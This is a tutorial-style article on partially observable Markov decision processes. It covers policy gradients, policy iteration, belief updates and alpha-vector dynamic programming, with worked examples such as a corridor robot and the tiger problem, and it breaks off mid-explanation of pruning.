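# Gradient methods and exact solution methods for partially observable Markov decision processes

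## Decisions when the state is hidden: the background

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the true state of its surroundings. At each step the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, takes an action and collects a reward. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the action. Researchers have used the model for robot navigation, machine maintenance and medical treatment, where sensors and tests give incomplete or unreliable information.

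Anyone with such a problem needs to know whether an exact solution is feasible and, if not, what they would lose by using a method that takes less computation. When the agent can see the state, an exact solution is generally feasible. Dynamic programming works backwards, using the value of later states to find the best action in earlier ones. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, it finds an optimal plan in about K⁴ operations, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026).

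Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning for POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, even over a fixed number of steps and even when each state always produces the same observation. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem. When there is no last step, no algorithm can solve the exact discounted problem for every POMDP, according to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026). *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) contains a similar proof for the problem of deciding whether the best achievable long-run average reaches a given threshold, under a broad class of risk measures (rules that turn an uncertain return into one score).

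These are all worst-case results, and some POMDPs are easier. Dobson and colleagues prove that near-optimal planning takes quasipolynomial time, with an exponent that grows only logarithmically, if a decoder can guess each state correctly from a single observation with at least some fixed probability.

Exact methods came first. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) addressed the control problem. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) showed that with finitely many decisions left, the optimal payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and outlined an algorithm that uses this shape. Gradient methods developed separately, from statistics and simulation. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*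 (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights along the gradient of expected reward. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011; first published in 2001) presented GPOMDP, which estimates an approximate gradient from one long run without access to the state.

### A robot in two corridors

A partially observable Markov decision process extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the current state. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(i) for being in state i, and probabilities p_ij(u) of moving from state i to state j after action u. Its defining assumption is the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, the past does not help predict the future. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in their 1999 survey, *Decision-Theoretic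 Planning*, that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If the past still matters, the modeller can often include the relevant part of it in the state.

A POMDP adds a set of observations and the probabilities ν_y(i) of observing y in state i. The agent's history is the full record of its observations and actions so far.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in a large office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the building has only a north corridor, a south corridor and a charging dock. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and nothing elsewhere. A left turn leads to the dock from the north corridor, and a right turn leads there from the south corridor. A wrong turn leaves the robot where it was.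 From the dock, it always moves to one of the two corridors, each with probability one half. Its camera can tell a corridor from the dock but cannot tell the corridors apart.

This problem is hard even though it has only three states. Having many states is a separate difficulty, which also arises in plain MDPs. The office robot in Boutilier and colleagues' example has five locations, five levels of tidiness in the lab and four yes-or-no features, such as whether mail is waiting. Together these give 400 states, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number.

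### Policies and what they earn

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on the information the agent has. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same information, while a stochastic policy may randomise. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. The notation μ(θ, y) denotes a memoryless policy with adjustable parameters θ, and μ_u(θ, y) is the probability of action u after observation y.

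For the corridor robot, the share of time at the dock depends heavily on the kind of policy:

| Policy | Information it uses | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | Current observation | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | Current observation | 1/3 |
| Turn left first, then right if still in a corridor | Last two observations | 2/5 |
| Take the correct turn | True state | 1/2 |

A robot that always turns left eventually enters the south corridor and never leaves. One that chooses each turn by tossing a coin needs two tries on average, so on average it reaches the dock every third step. Remembering one failed turn cuts the average to one and a half tries. A robot that can see the state always turns correctly on the first try.

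Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about their larger building: a robot without memory has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and randomness helps it escape loops. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much reward an agent without memory can miss, using a POMDP with two look-alike states. In each state, the correct action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is correct. A wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent in place. From the second step at the latest, any deterministic memoryless policy receives −R at every step. Choosing actions by coin toss averages zero, and an agent that could see the state would earn R every time. Because R can be arbitrarily large, so can the gap between the deterministic policy and the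 coin toss, and the gap between the coin toss and an agent that sees the state.

In general, the best policy for a POMDP depends on the whole history. The agent can compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, without losing any information useful for its decisions.

"Best" also needs a yardstick. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) covers the usual ones: total reward over a fixed number of steps, discounted reward and average reward. Discounted reward multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for a discount γ between 0 and 1. It equals the expected total if the task has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. Average reward is the long-run reward per step:

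η(θ) = lim (1/T) E[r(X_0) + r(X_1) + … + r(X_{T−1})] as T → ∞,

where X_t is the state at step t.

In a discounted MDP, some policy is best from every starting state, but memoryless policies in a POMDP carry no such guarantee. Singh and colleagues give a four-state example in which any change that raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another, so the designer has to decide how much each starting point counts. Using average reward settles this choice because it weights states by the time the agent spends in them. With the same weights, discounted reward equals η/(1 − γ), where η is the average reward and γ is the discount factor, so the two criteria rank policies identically. They can disagree when discounted reward is measured from one particular starting state.

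### From a fixed policy to a Markov chain

Once θ is fixed, a memoryless policy leaves no decisions to make, and the POMDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain, a process that hops between states with fixed probabilities. To find the probability of a hop from i to j, average over what the agent might observe in state i and what it might then do:

p_ij(θ) = Σ_y Σ_u ν_y(i) μ_u(θ, y) p_ij(u).

Let θ be the probability that the robot turns left in a corridor. The only possible observation there is "corridor", so the robot goes to the dock with probability θ from the north corridor and 1 − θ from the south corridor. When a state can produce several observations, this probability is an average over them. Suppose the corridors had signs, the camera read the north sign correctly 80 percent of the time, and the robot turned left with probability 0.9 after reading "north" and 0.3 after reading "south".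 Its chance of going from the north corridor to the dock would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Collect the numbers p_ij(θ) in a matrix P(θ). The stationary distribution π is the list of long-run shares of time in each state. One more step of the chain leaves these shares unchanged, so they satisfy π′P = π′, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. If the chain has only one such distribution, the starting state has no effect on average reward, which becomes a weighted sum:

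η(θ) = Σ_i π(i) r(i) = π′r.

With θ = 0.9 and no signs, the robot spends about 8 percent of its time in the north corridor, 76 percent in the south corridor and 15 percent at the dock, and η is about 0.15. Here π always means the stationary distribution, though many papers use it for a policy.

### Mixing time

Two chains can have the same stationary distribution and approach it at very different speeds. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps before a chain's starting state has little effect on its distribution. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a conference paper from 2000, define it as the first t at which the distributions after t steps from any two starting states differ by at most 1/e, about 0.37. The difference is the sum over all states of the absolute differences in probability.

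Leskelä (2012) simulates a two-state chain in *Frog in a lily pond*. Each day a frog on the east pad jumps west with probability 0.2, and a frog on the west pad jumps east with probability 0.1. In the long run the frog spends a third of its days on the east pad. After one day, the probability of being on the east pad is 0.8 for a frog that began there and 0.1 for a frog that began in the west. The gap between these probabilities is 0.7, and it is multiplied by 0.7 each day after that. The sum in the definition is therefore 2 × 0.7^t after t days, which first drops below 0.37 on day five.

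If both jumps are ten times rarer, the frog still spends a third of its days in the east, but the gap shrinks only to 0.97 times its size each day, and the mixing time becomes 56 days.

Mixing matters to anyone who estimates a policy's long-run reward by running it. If the corridor robot turns left with probability 0.99, each visit to the south corridor lasts 100 steps on average, so a run of 50 steps gives a poor estimate.

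### Climbing the gradient

Average reward is now a function of the parameters, and the task is to find parameters that make it large. The gradient ∇η(θ) is a list with one slope per parameter, each the rate at which η rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Taken together, the slopes point in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient ascent computes them, takes a small step that way and repeats:

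θ ← θ + (step size) × ∇η(θ).

For the corridor robot, η(θ) = x/(1 + x) with x = 2θ(1 − θ), and the slope is (2 − 4θ)/(1 + x)². At θ = 0.9 the slope is about −1.15, so the robot should turn left less often. With a step size of 0.1, two steps take θ to 0.785 and then 0.721, while average reward rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and then 0.29. Further steps approach the coin toss, θ = 0.5, where the slope is zero and η is 1/3. (In practice programmers usually let θ be any real number and pass it through a function that returns a probability, so no step can leave the permitted range.) Here η has a single peak, but in other problems it can have several, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

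Stochastic policies are useful here for a second reason. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action switches abruptly when two scores cross, and the average reward can jump at that point, leaving no gradient to follow. Stochastic policies avoid this when their action probabilities vary smoothly with the scores.

Baxter and Bartlett object to learning a value for each state and acting on those values, because accurate values can still produce a bad policy. In some MDPs, every estimated value can be within ε of the true value and the policy that acts greedily on the estimates still loses 2γε/(1 − γ) of discounted reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the loss is 19.8, out of a total that cannot exceed 100 if the reward at each step is at most 1. This is a worst case, and programs that learned approximate values have played backgammon and checkers very well. Gradient ascent on η at least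 works on the quantity the designer cares about.

The main symbols are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | States |
| u, y | An action and an observation |
| ν_y(i) | Probability of observation y in state i |
| μ_u(θ, y) | Probability of action u after observation y, with parameters θ |
| p_ij(u), p_ij(θ) | Probability of moving from i to j under action u, or under the policy with parameters θ |
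| r | Rewards, one per state |
| π | Stationary distribution |
| η(θ), ∇η | Average reward and its exact gradient |
| γ | The problem's discount, where it has one |
| β | A gradient estimator's own discount, which trades bias for variance |

### Two kinds of approximation

People who turn from exact planning to gradient ascent usually make two approximations at once, and it pays to keep them apart.

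One is to search a smaller family of policies. The best memoryless policy for the corridor robot earns 1/3, and no gradient method can exceed that within the memoryless family. A policy that uses the last two observations can earn 2/5. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) treats policies that use such short windows as memoryless policies on an enlarged state, so the same methods apply to both. Finite-state controllers, which update a fixed number of internal memory states, are another way to enlarge the family. Memory makes the search harder, though. In 2002, when Aberdeen and Baxter wrote *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025), gradient methods had shown promise on problems that memoryless policies could handle but had done less well where memory was necessary.

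Even a small family of policies can be hard to search. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, as Dobson and colleagues note in their review of earlier results, so a fast exact method for every case is unlikely. Gradient ascent has the weaker goal of finding a policy that no small change to the parameters would improve.

The other approximation is to follow an inexact gradient within the chosen family. If the model is known and has few states, linear algebra gives ∇η exactly, even when the state is hidden. Baxter and Bartlett see little point in computing the exact gradient for an MDP of that size, because policy iteration with a table would find the optimal policy. They allow that it may still be useful for a POMDP, since no tractable dynamic programming method exists. When there are too many states or the probabilities are unknown, the designer has to estimate the gradient from runs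 of the system, and the estimate will be noisy and often biased. Following it can still increase η, provided that on average it points within 90 degrees of the true gradient.

In the corridor, an inexact gradient that left the robot at θ = 0.55 instead of 0.5 would lower its average reward by about 0.002. The lack of memory lowers it by 0.067. The remaining loss of 0.1 is the difference between the best policy with memory and a robot that can see which corridor it is in. This loss comes from the hidden state itself, and only a better sensor would recover it.

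## Exact solution when the state is visible: policy iteration with a table

If the corridor robot had a sensor that could distinguish north from south, its problem would be an ordinary MDP, and policy iteration would solve it exactly. Ronald Howard published it in 1960. The method keeps a table with one action and one value for each state, and alternates two steps until the actions stop changing.

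The first step evaluates the current policy. Let u(i) be the action listed for state i, and V(i) the discounted reward that the policy collects from state i onwards. This value is the state's own reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow:

V(i) = r(i) + γ Σ_j p_ij(u(i)) V(j).

With one equation and one unknown per state, ordinary linear algebra gives every V(i) exactly.

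The second step improves the policy. For each state i, it computes Σ_j p_ij(u) V(j), the average value of the next state, for every action u and selects the action with the highest result. If the current action ties for the highest, the step keeps it. The algorithm stops when no state changes its action.

Average reward needs a small change, because the undiscounted total usually grows without limit. In place of V, the table holds a relative value h(i), which measures how much more reward the agent eventually collects by starting in state i than by starting in some reference state:

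h(i) = r(i) − η + Σ_j p_ij(u(i)) h(j).

The average reward η is an extra unknown, so we set h to 0 in the reference state. The improvement step uses h in place of V. This version works as long as each policy it evaluates has a single stationary distribution.

Suppose the robot with the better sensor starts with "always turn left". It eventually gets stuck in the south corridor, so η = 0. With the south corridor as the reference state, the equations give a relative value of 2 for both the north corridor and the dock, since a robot starting in either place visits the dock twice on average before it gets stuck. In the south corridor, a right turn leads to the dock (value 2) and a left turn keeps the robot where it is (value 0), so the robot switches to right. In the north corridor the two turns tie, because the dock and the north corridor have the same relative value. The robot therefore keeps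 turning left there, and after one round it takes every turn correctly and earns 1/2 per step.

Without the rule about ties, the robot might switch to "always turn right", get stuck in the north corridor, switch back in the next round and alternate between the two policies forever.

### Why the end point is the best policy

If the agent uses the new actions for one step and then returns to the old policy, it does at least as well from every state as it did before, because the improvement step chose the new actions by this test. Using the new actions for two steps is at least as good as using them for one, because wherever the agent lands after the first step, another new action is at least as good as returning to the old policy immediately. By the same argument, each further step never lowers the value, and in the limit the agent always follows the new policy. The new policy is therefore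 at least as good as the old one from every state, and strictly better from any state whose action changed.

Policy iteration can raise the value of one state without lowering the value of any other, because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. An agent that confuses two states must choose its action the same way in both, which is why Singh and colleagues could find a POMDP where raising the value of one observation always lowers the value of another.

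The same reasoning shows that the final table is optimal from every starting state, even compared with policies that use memory or randomise. If no single change of action helps in any state, then following another policy for one step, two steps or forever does not help either. The method must eventually stop, because there are only |A|^|S| possible tables (|A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states) and each new table is better than the last, so none repeats.

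For average reward, one formula covers both improvement and optimality:

η_new − η_old = Σ_i π_new(i) [Σ_j p_ij(u_new(i)) h(j) − Σ_j p_ij(u_old(i)) h(j)].

The formula comes from multiplying the old policy's equation for h(i) by π_new(i), the share of time that the new policy spends in state i, and summing over the states. Most of the terms cancel because one more step of the new chain leaves π_new unchanged. The bracket is the gain from changing the action in state i for one step. If no action makes the bracket positive in any state, no policy has a higher average reward than the old one. A better action in a state the new policy never visits adds nothing to η, because π_new(i) is zero there.

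### A three-state problem solved by hand

Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, test their gradient methods on an MDP with states A, B and C. The agent receives a reward of 1 in C and nothing in A or B. It has two actions, with these transition probabilities:

| Current state | Action | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | a1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
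| A or C | a2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | a1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | a2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Start with "always a1". From any state, the chance of being in C at the next step is 0.2, so η = 0.2. With A as the reference state, the equations for the relative values are

0 = −0.2 + 0.8 h(B) + 0.2 h(C)
h(B) = −0.2 + 0.2 h(C)
h(C) = 1 − 0.2 + 0.8 h(B) + 0.2 h(C).

The solution is h(B) = 0 and h(C) = 1. h(C) exceeds the values of the other two states by exactly C's reward, because the value of what follows the current step is the same from every starting state.

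In the improvement step, the average relative value of the next state is therefore the probability of reaching C. That is 0.2 for a1 and 0.8 for a2, so all three states switch to a2. The formula above gives a predicted gain of 0.6, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.2 to 0.8. Evaluating "always a2" gives the same relative values, so no action changes and the method stops at the optimum after evaluating two of the eight deterministic policies.

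| | Always a1 | Always a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in A, B, C | 0.36, 0.44, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.17, 0.80 |
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relative values of A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Discounted values of A, B, C with γ = 0.9 | 1.8, 1.8, 2.8 | 7.2, 7.2, 8.2 |

### The cost of a round and the number of rounds

One round takes about |S|²|A| + |S|³ arithmetic operations. The improvement step takes about |S|²|A| because it averages over up to |S| next states for each action in each state, and solving the linear system takes about |S|³. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a round takes about a billion operations, and the improvement step accounts for about 1 percent of them.

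In theory, evaluation can take fewer operations. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) gives the number as |S|^ω, where ω is the exponent for multiplying two large matrices. According to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI proved in November 2026 that ω is exactly 2.25. Methods with such low exponents tend to be faster only on enormous matrices, so ordinary software still takes roughly |S|³ operations.

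Value iteration avoids solving the linear system. It repeatedly replaces each V(i) with r(i) plus γ times the highest expected value of the next state over all actions. Each round takes about |S|²|A| operations, but value iteration usually needs many more rounds than policy iteration. Modified policy iteration is a compromise that evaluates each policy only roughly before improving it, and it often works very well.

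How many rounds can policy iteration take? Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, proved that it is at most a constant times

(m / (1 − γ)) × log(1 / (1 − γ)),

where m is the number of state–action pairs. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 4.6 million before the constant. Ordinary problems need far fewer rounds than that.

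The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and researchers long wondered whether this was a weakness of the proofs or of the method. Many hoped that deterministic MDPs, where each action in a state leads to one fixed next state, would be easier. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a 2012 conjecture that policy iteration never needs more rounds on these problems than there are state–action pairs, and constructs examples where the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of states.

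Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, refuted the conjecture. They built deterministic MDPs, with at most two actions per state, in which the successive policies follow the steps of a binary counter. By their formula, a 20-bit counter needs 2,369 states, and policy iteration takes about a million rounds to finish. This does not contradict Scherrer's bound, because the discount in that example is within 4^−2369 of 1.

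They proved a similar exponential result for average reward, with at most four actions per state. But the rewards in those examples are very large. Policy iteration on average reward takes only polynomial time in a deterministic MDP when the rewards are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of the number of states.

Changing the action in every state at once is part of the trouble. Dantzig's rule changes the action only in the state with the largest gain, then evaluates the policy again. On deterministic MDPs, the number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions for any discount factor.

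A designer worried about the worst case can also use linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The optimal values of a discounted MDP are the smallest numbers V(i) that satisfy

V(i) ≥ r(i) + γ Σ_j p_ij(u) V(j) for every state i and action u.

Until recently, the best general guarantee for linear programming was weakly polynomial, which means that the number of operations can grow with the number of digits in the input (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). A discount γ extremely close to 1 has many digits. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes this dependence (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Any discounted MDP can therefore be solved exactly in a polynomial number of arithmetic operations, however close γ is to 1.

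Graur and his co-authors improve the running time for a fixed discount in another way. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a policy at random, solves the MDP approximately and discards actions that cannot belong to any optimal policy. The expected number of repetitions is roughly the number of states, while their deterministic version may need one repetition for every state–action pair.

Policy iteration is still practical for a problem with a few thousand visible states and a known model. The worst cases are artificial, and an ordinary computer can handle the linear algebra.

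### Where the table fails

Policy iteration runs in polynomial time in the number of states, but that number doubles with each yes-or-no variable. This table shows the cost of a single evaluation for a problem with only yes-or-no variables, on a machine that does a trillion operations per second:

| Variables | States | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.001 seconds |
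| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 39 million years |

In many real problems each state has only a few possible successors, and software that takes advantage of this can do much better. But the table still needs one entry per state, so for 50 variables the values alone would fill about 9 petabytes.

A table is even less practical when the state variables are continuous. In one of the experiments by Baxter and colleagues, a controller pushes a puck around a square towards a target, and the reward is minus the distance between them. A controller that maximizes only the next reward overshoots the target, so a good controller has to plan ahead. The state is six numbers, two each for the puck's position, the puck's velocity and the target's position. Dividing the range of each number into 100 cells would give 10¹² states.

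Policy iteration also needs the probabilities p_ij(u), which may be unknown. If there are few states and the agent can see them, the designer can try every action in every state, count how often each next state follows, and solve the estimated model. For the three-state MDP, it takes about 6,000 tries to estimate a probability of 0.8 to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. Choosing the right action takes far fewer, since the designer only has to learn which action leads to C more often. In a very large problem, however, most states never appear in the data.

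When the state is hidden, the agent cannot use even a correct table. The corridor robot's table lists "left" for north and "right" for south, but its camera reports only "corridor", so it cannot tell which entry applies. More computing power or data would not help. Keeping one entry per observation and improving those entries does not help either, because a new action changes how often each hidden state lies behind an observation, and the argument for steady improvement no longer holds.

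### Approximate values, and how they can mislead

When the table is too large, the usual first remedy is to approximate the value function. The designer describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and learns one weight per feature instead of storing a value for every state. A state's estimated value is the weighted sum of its features. The weights can be learned from experience, so estimating values doesn't always require a model. In each state, the greedy policy then picks the action with the best average estimated value at the next step.

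Baxter and Bartlett use an MDP of only two states to show how fitting values can lead to a bad policy. State 1 gives no reward and state 2 gives a reward of 1. From either state, action u1 leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and action u2 leads there with probability 1/3, so the best policy is always u1. Under that policy the agent spends a third of its time in state 1 and two thirds in state 2, and the true values are

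V(1) = 2γ / (3(1 − γ)) and V(2) = V(1) + 1.

We can approximate these values with a single weight w and a feature that equals 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, which gives estimates of 2w and w. If w is negative, state 2 has the higher estimate and the greedy policy is optimal, so the approximation can represent the right decision.

Suppose a learner watches the optimal policy and fits w by TD(1), a version of temporal-difference learning, a popular way to learn values from experience. With linear estimates, TD(1) converges to the weight with the smallest average squared error, where each state counts in proportion to the time the policy spends there. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

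w* = [(1/3) × 2 × V(1) + (2/3) × 1 × V(2)] / [(1/3) × 2² + (2/3) × 1²] = (3 + γ) / (9(1 − γ)).

(Baxter and Bartlett write α for the discount.) This is positive for every discount, which is the wrong sign, so the learner's greedy policy always takes the worse action even though its training data came only from the best policy.

With γ = 0.9, the true values are 6 and 7, and w* is about 4.33, so the estimates are 8.67 and 4.33, with an average squared error of 7.1. A weight of −1 gives estimates of −2 and −1 and an error of 64, nine times as large, but it produces the optimal policy. Acting on the better fit lowers the average reward from 2/3 to 1/3. The better fit ranks the two states in the wrong order because both true values are large and nearly equal, while the decision depends only on the difference of 1 between them. A single weight cannot fit both values, and minimizing the squared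 error mostly gets their overall size right.

The same thing can happen with more than one weight. Baxter and colleagues gave their three-state MDP two features per state, (12/18, 6/18) for A, (6/18, 12/18) for B and (5/18, 5/18) for C. Setting both weights to −1 would rank C highest and make the greedy policy optimal. With γ = 0.9, however, the best fit under "always a2" gives estimates of 15.9 for A, 8.9 for B and 6.9 for C, against true values of 7.2, 7.2 and 8.2. The estimate is worst for A, where the optimal policy spends only a thirtieth of its time. Because the estimates rank C last, the greedy policy is again "always a1", which earns 0.2 instead of 0.8.

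These examples prove that fitting values and then acting greedily can make a policy worse, even when the approximation could represent an optimal one, but they do not show how often this happens. Baxter and colleagues chose their features to produce the failure, and call them a "rather odd choice". Adding a constant feature would let the weights match the true values exactly in both examples, which would remove the problem. Fitting relative values, shifted so that their long-run average is zero, also helps. The two-state weight becomes −1/9, which has the right sign. The improvement is only partial in the three-state MDP, where the greedy policy still chooses a1 in B and earns 0.7.

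Value methods have had large successes in practice. Besides backgammon and checkers, Baxter and Bartlett list chess, job-shop scheduling and the allocation of radio channels in mobile-phone networks. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined a learned value function with a learned policy and a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. These methods lack the guarantee that comes with a full table, so a designer has to measure the reward of the resulting policy rather than rely on a small fitting error.

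## Exact solution when the state is hidden: dynamic programming over beliefs

A robot that cannot tell two corridors apart can still track how likely it is to be in each one. Its belief b assigns a probability b(i) to each hidden state i. Dynamic programming can work on beliefs much as it does on visible states, but a table with one row per belief would need infinitely many rows.

### The belief update

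Suppose an agent with belief b takes action u and then observes y. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b_new(j) = ν_y(j) Σ_i p_ij(u) b(i) / Pr(y | b, u).

The sum is the probability of arriving in state j, before accounting for the observation y. Multiplying by ν_y(j) gives more weight to states where y is likely. The denominator is the numerator summed over all j, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

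Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent would hit a wall, it stays where it is. At first the agent knows only that it is not at the goal.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
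| Starting belief | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| After a move east, before looking | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| After another move east and still no goal | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.74 |

In the second row, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1/3, which is 0.9 × 1/3 from square 2 plus 0.1 × 1/3 from square 4. When it doesn't see the goal, it sets the goal's entry to zero and divides the others by the remaining 2/3. After two moves it is fairly confident that it is at the east end, although it has seen the same thing at every step.

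### Why the belief is enough

The agent can choose actions as well from its belief as from its whole history. Given the current state, the future doesn't depend on the past, so two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for all future observations and rewards, whatever the agent does next. The agent can also compute its next belief from the current one, its action and the new observation, so it doesn't need to store the history.

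An agent needs to know more than the most likely state to choose the best action. If one agent is 51 percent sure it is in the north corridor and another is 99 percent sure, both have the same most likely state, but the first may do better to look for a sign before it turns. Actions that gather information need no special treatment in a POMDP. They are worth taking when the better-informed belief leads to enough extra reward to make up for any reward given up to get it.

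Replacing states with beliefs turns the POMDP into an MDP whose state the agent can always see. The reward at belief b is Σ_i b(i) r(i). If the model is correct, the beliefs are the true probabilities, so the agent can't increase its reward by being optimistic.

For the corridor robot, the new MDP has only four reachable states: the robot is certain it is at the dock, considers the two corridors equally likely, is certain it is in the north corridor, or is certain it is in the south corridor. Policy iteration on these four states gives the policy "turn left first, then right if still in a corridor". It also proves that no policy can earn more than 2/5 without a better sensor, however much memory the policy uses.

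In a problem with n states, the possible beliefs form a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions. Even if every probability is rounded to the nearest hundredth, a problem with 10 states has about 4 trillion possible beliefs. Updating a belief is much easier than choosing the best action for it. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) points out that robots can track beliefs over a million states in real time, but computing an exactly optimal policy appears infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

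### Alpha-vectors

Exact solvers avoid the infinite table by storing plans instead of beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two hidden states. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door. The reward depends on the action here, so we write it as r(i, u).

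With one decision left, the payoffs for the tiger being on the left and on the right are (−100, 10) for opening the left door, (10, −100) for opening the right door and (−1, −1) for listening. These pairs are called alpha-vectors and have one entry per hidden state. An action's value at belief b is the weighted average Σ_i b(i) α(i), and the best value is the maximum over the three vectors. If the tiger is on the left with probability q, opening the right door has value 110q − 100, which exceeds the value of listening, −1, only if q is above 0.9.

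With two decisions left, a plan consists of a first action and a second action for each of the two possible observations, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. One plan is to listen, open the right door if the tiger sounds as if it is on the left, and otherwise listen again. If the tiger really is on the left, this plan earns −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35 on average. If the tiger is on the right, it earns −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85. Only five of the 27 plans are needed to cover every belief, and all five begin by listening:

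| After hearing "left" | After hearing "right" | Value if tiger is left | Value if tiger is right | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | Open left | −101 | 9 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Listen | Open left | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen | Listen | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Open right | Listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Open right | Open right | 9 | −101 | 0.98 to 1 |

(In the first and last rows, opening the door first and listening afterwards has the same value.) Listening once and then opening the door on the quieter side is worth −7.5 wherever the tiger is, because the hint is only 85 percent reliable and opening the wrong door gives a reward of −100.

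In general, each new vector comes from an action u and a choice of one old vector α_y for each observation y:

α_new(i) = r(i, u) + γ Σ_j p_ij(u) Σ_y ν_y(j) α_y(j).

(If the observation also depends on the action, as it does here, so does ν_y(j).) An exact backup computes this for every action and every such choice, which plans one step further ahead. It covers all beliefs at once because the value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief. The maximum of several linear functions is piecewise linear and convex, the shape Smallwood and Sondik found. Convexity means that knowledge of the state is valuable. In the tiger problem, the best value is 9 when the agent knows where the tiger is and −2 when it has no idea.

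### How fast the vectors multiply

If the old set has N vectors, there are N^|O| ways to assign one to each observation, where |O| is the number of observations. With |A| actions, one backup therefore turns N vectors into |A| × N^|O|. The tiger problem has 3 actions and 2 observations. The set starts as a single vector of zeros, for when no decisions are left, and grows to 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907 vectors over four backups. With 5 observations, the third backup would produce about 6 × 10¹⁴ vectors.

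The number of hidden states sets the length of each vector but does not appear in this formula. The number of vectors depends on how many different ways the agent could respond to what it observes, so a problem with two states can be very hard if the agent has to plan far ahead.

Most of these vectors are useless, and pruning removes them. It can discard a vector if, at every belief, some other vector is at least as good, even if that other vector differs from belief to belief. Suppose the agent had a further action with payoffs (4, −60) when one decision is left. Neither listening nor opening the right door is better than this action in both states. But listening is better than it whenever q is at most 0.9, and opening the right door is better than it above that, so the extra action is never the best choice.

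With many states, a solver checks this by linear programming. To test a vector α, it looks for the belief b where α exceeds the other vectors by the largest margin δ:

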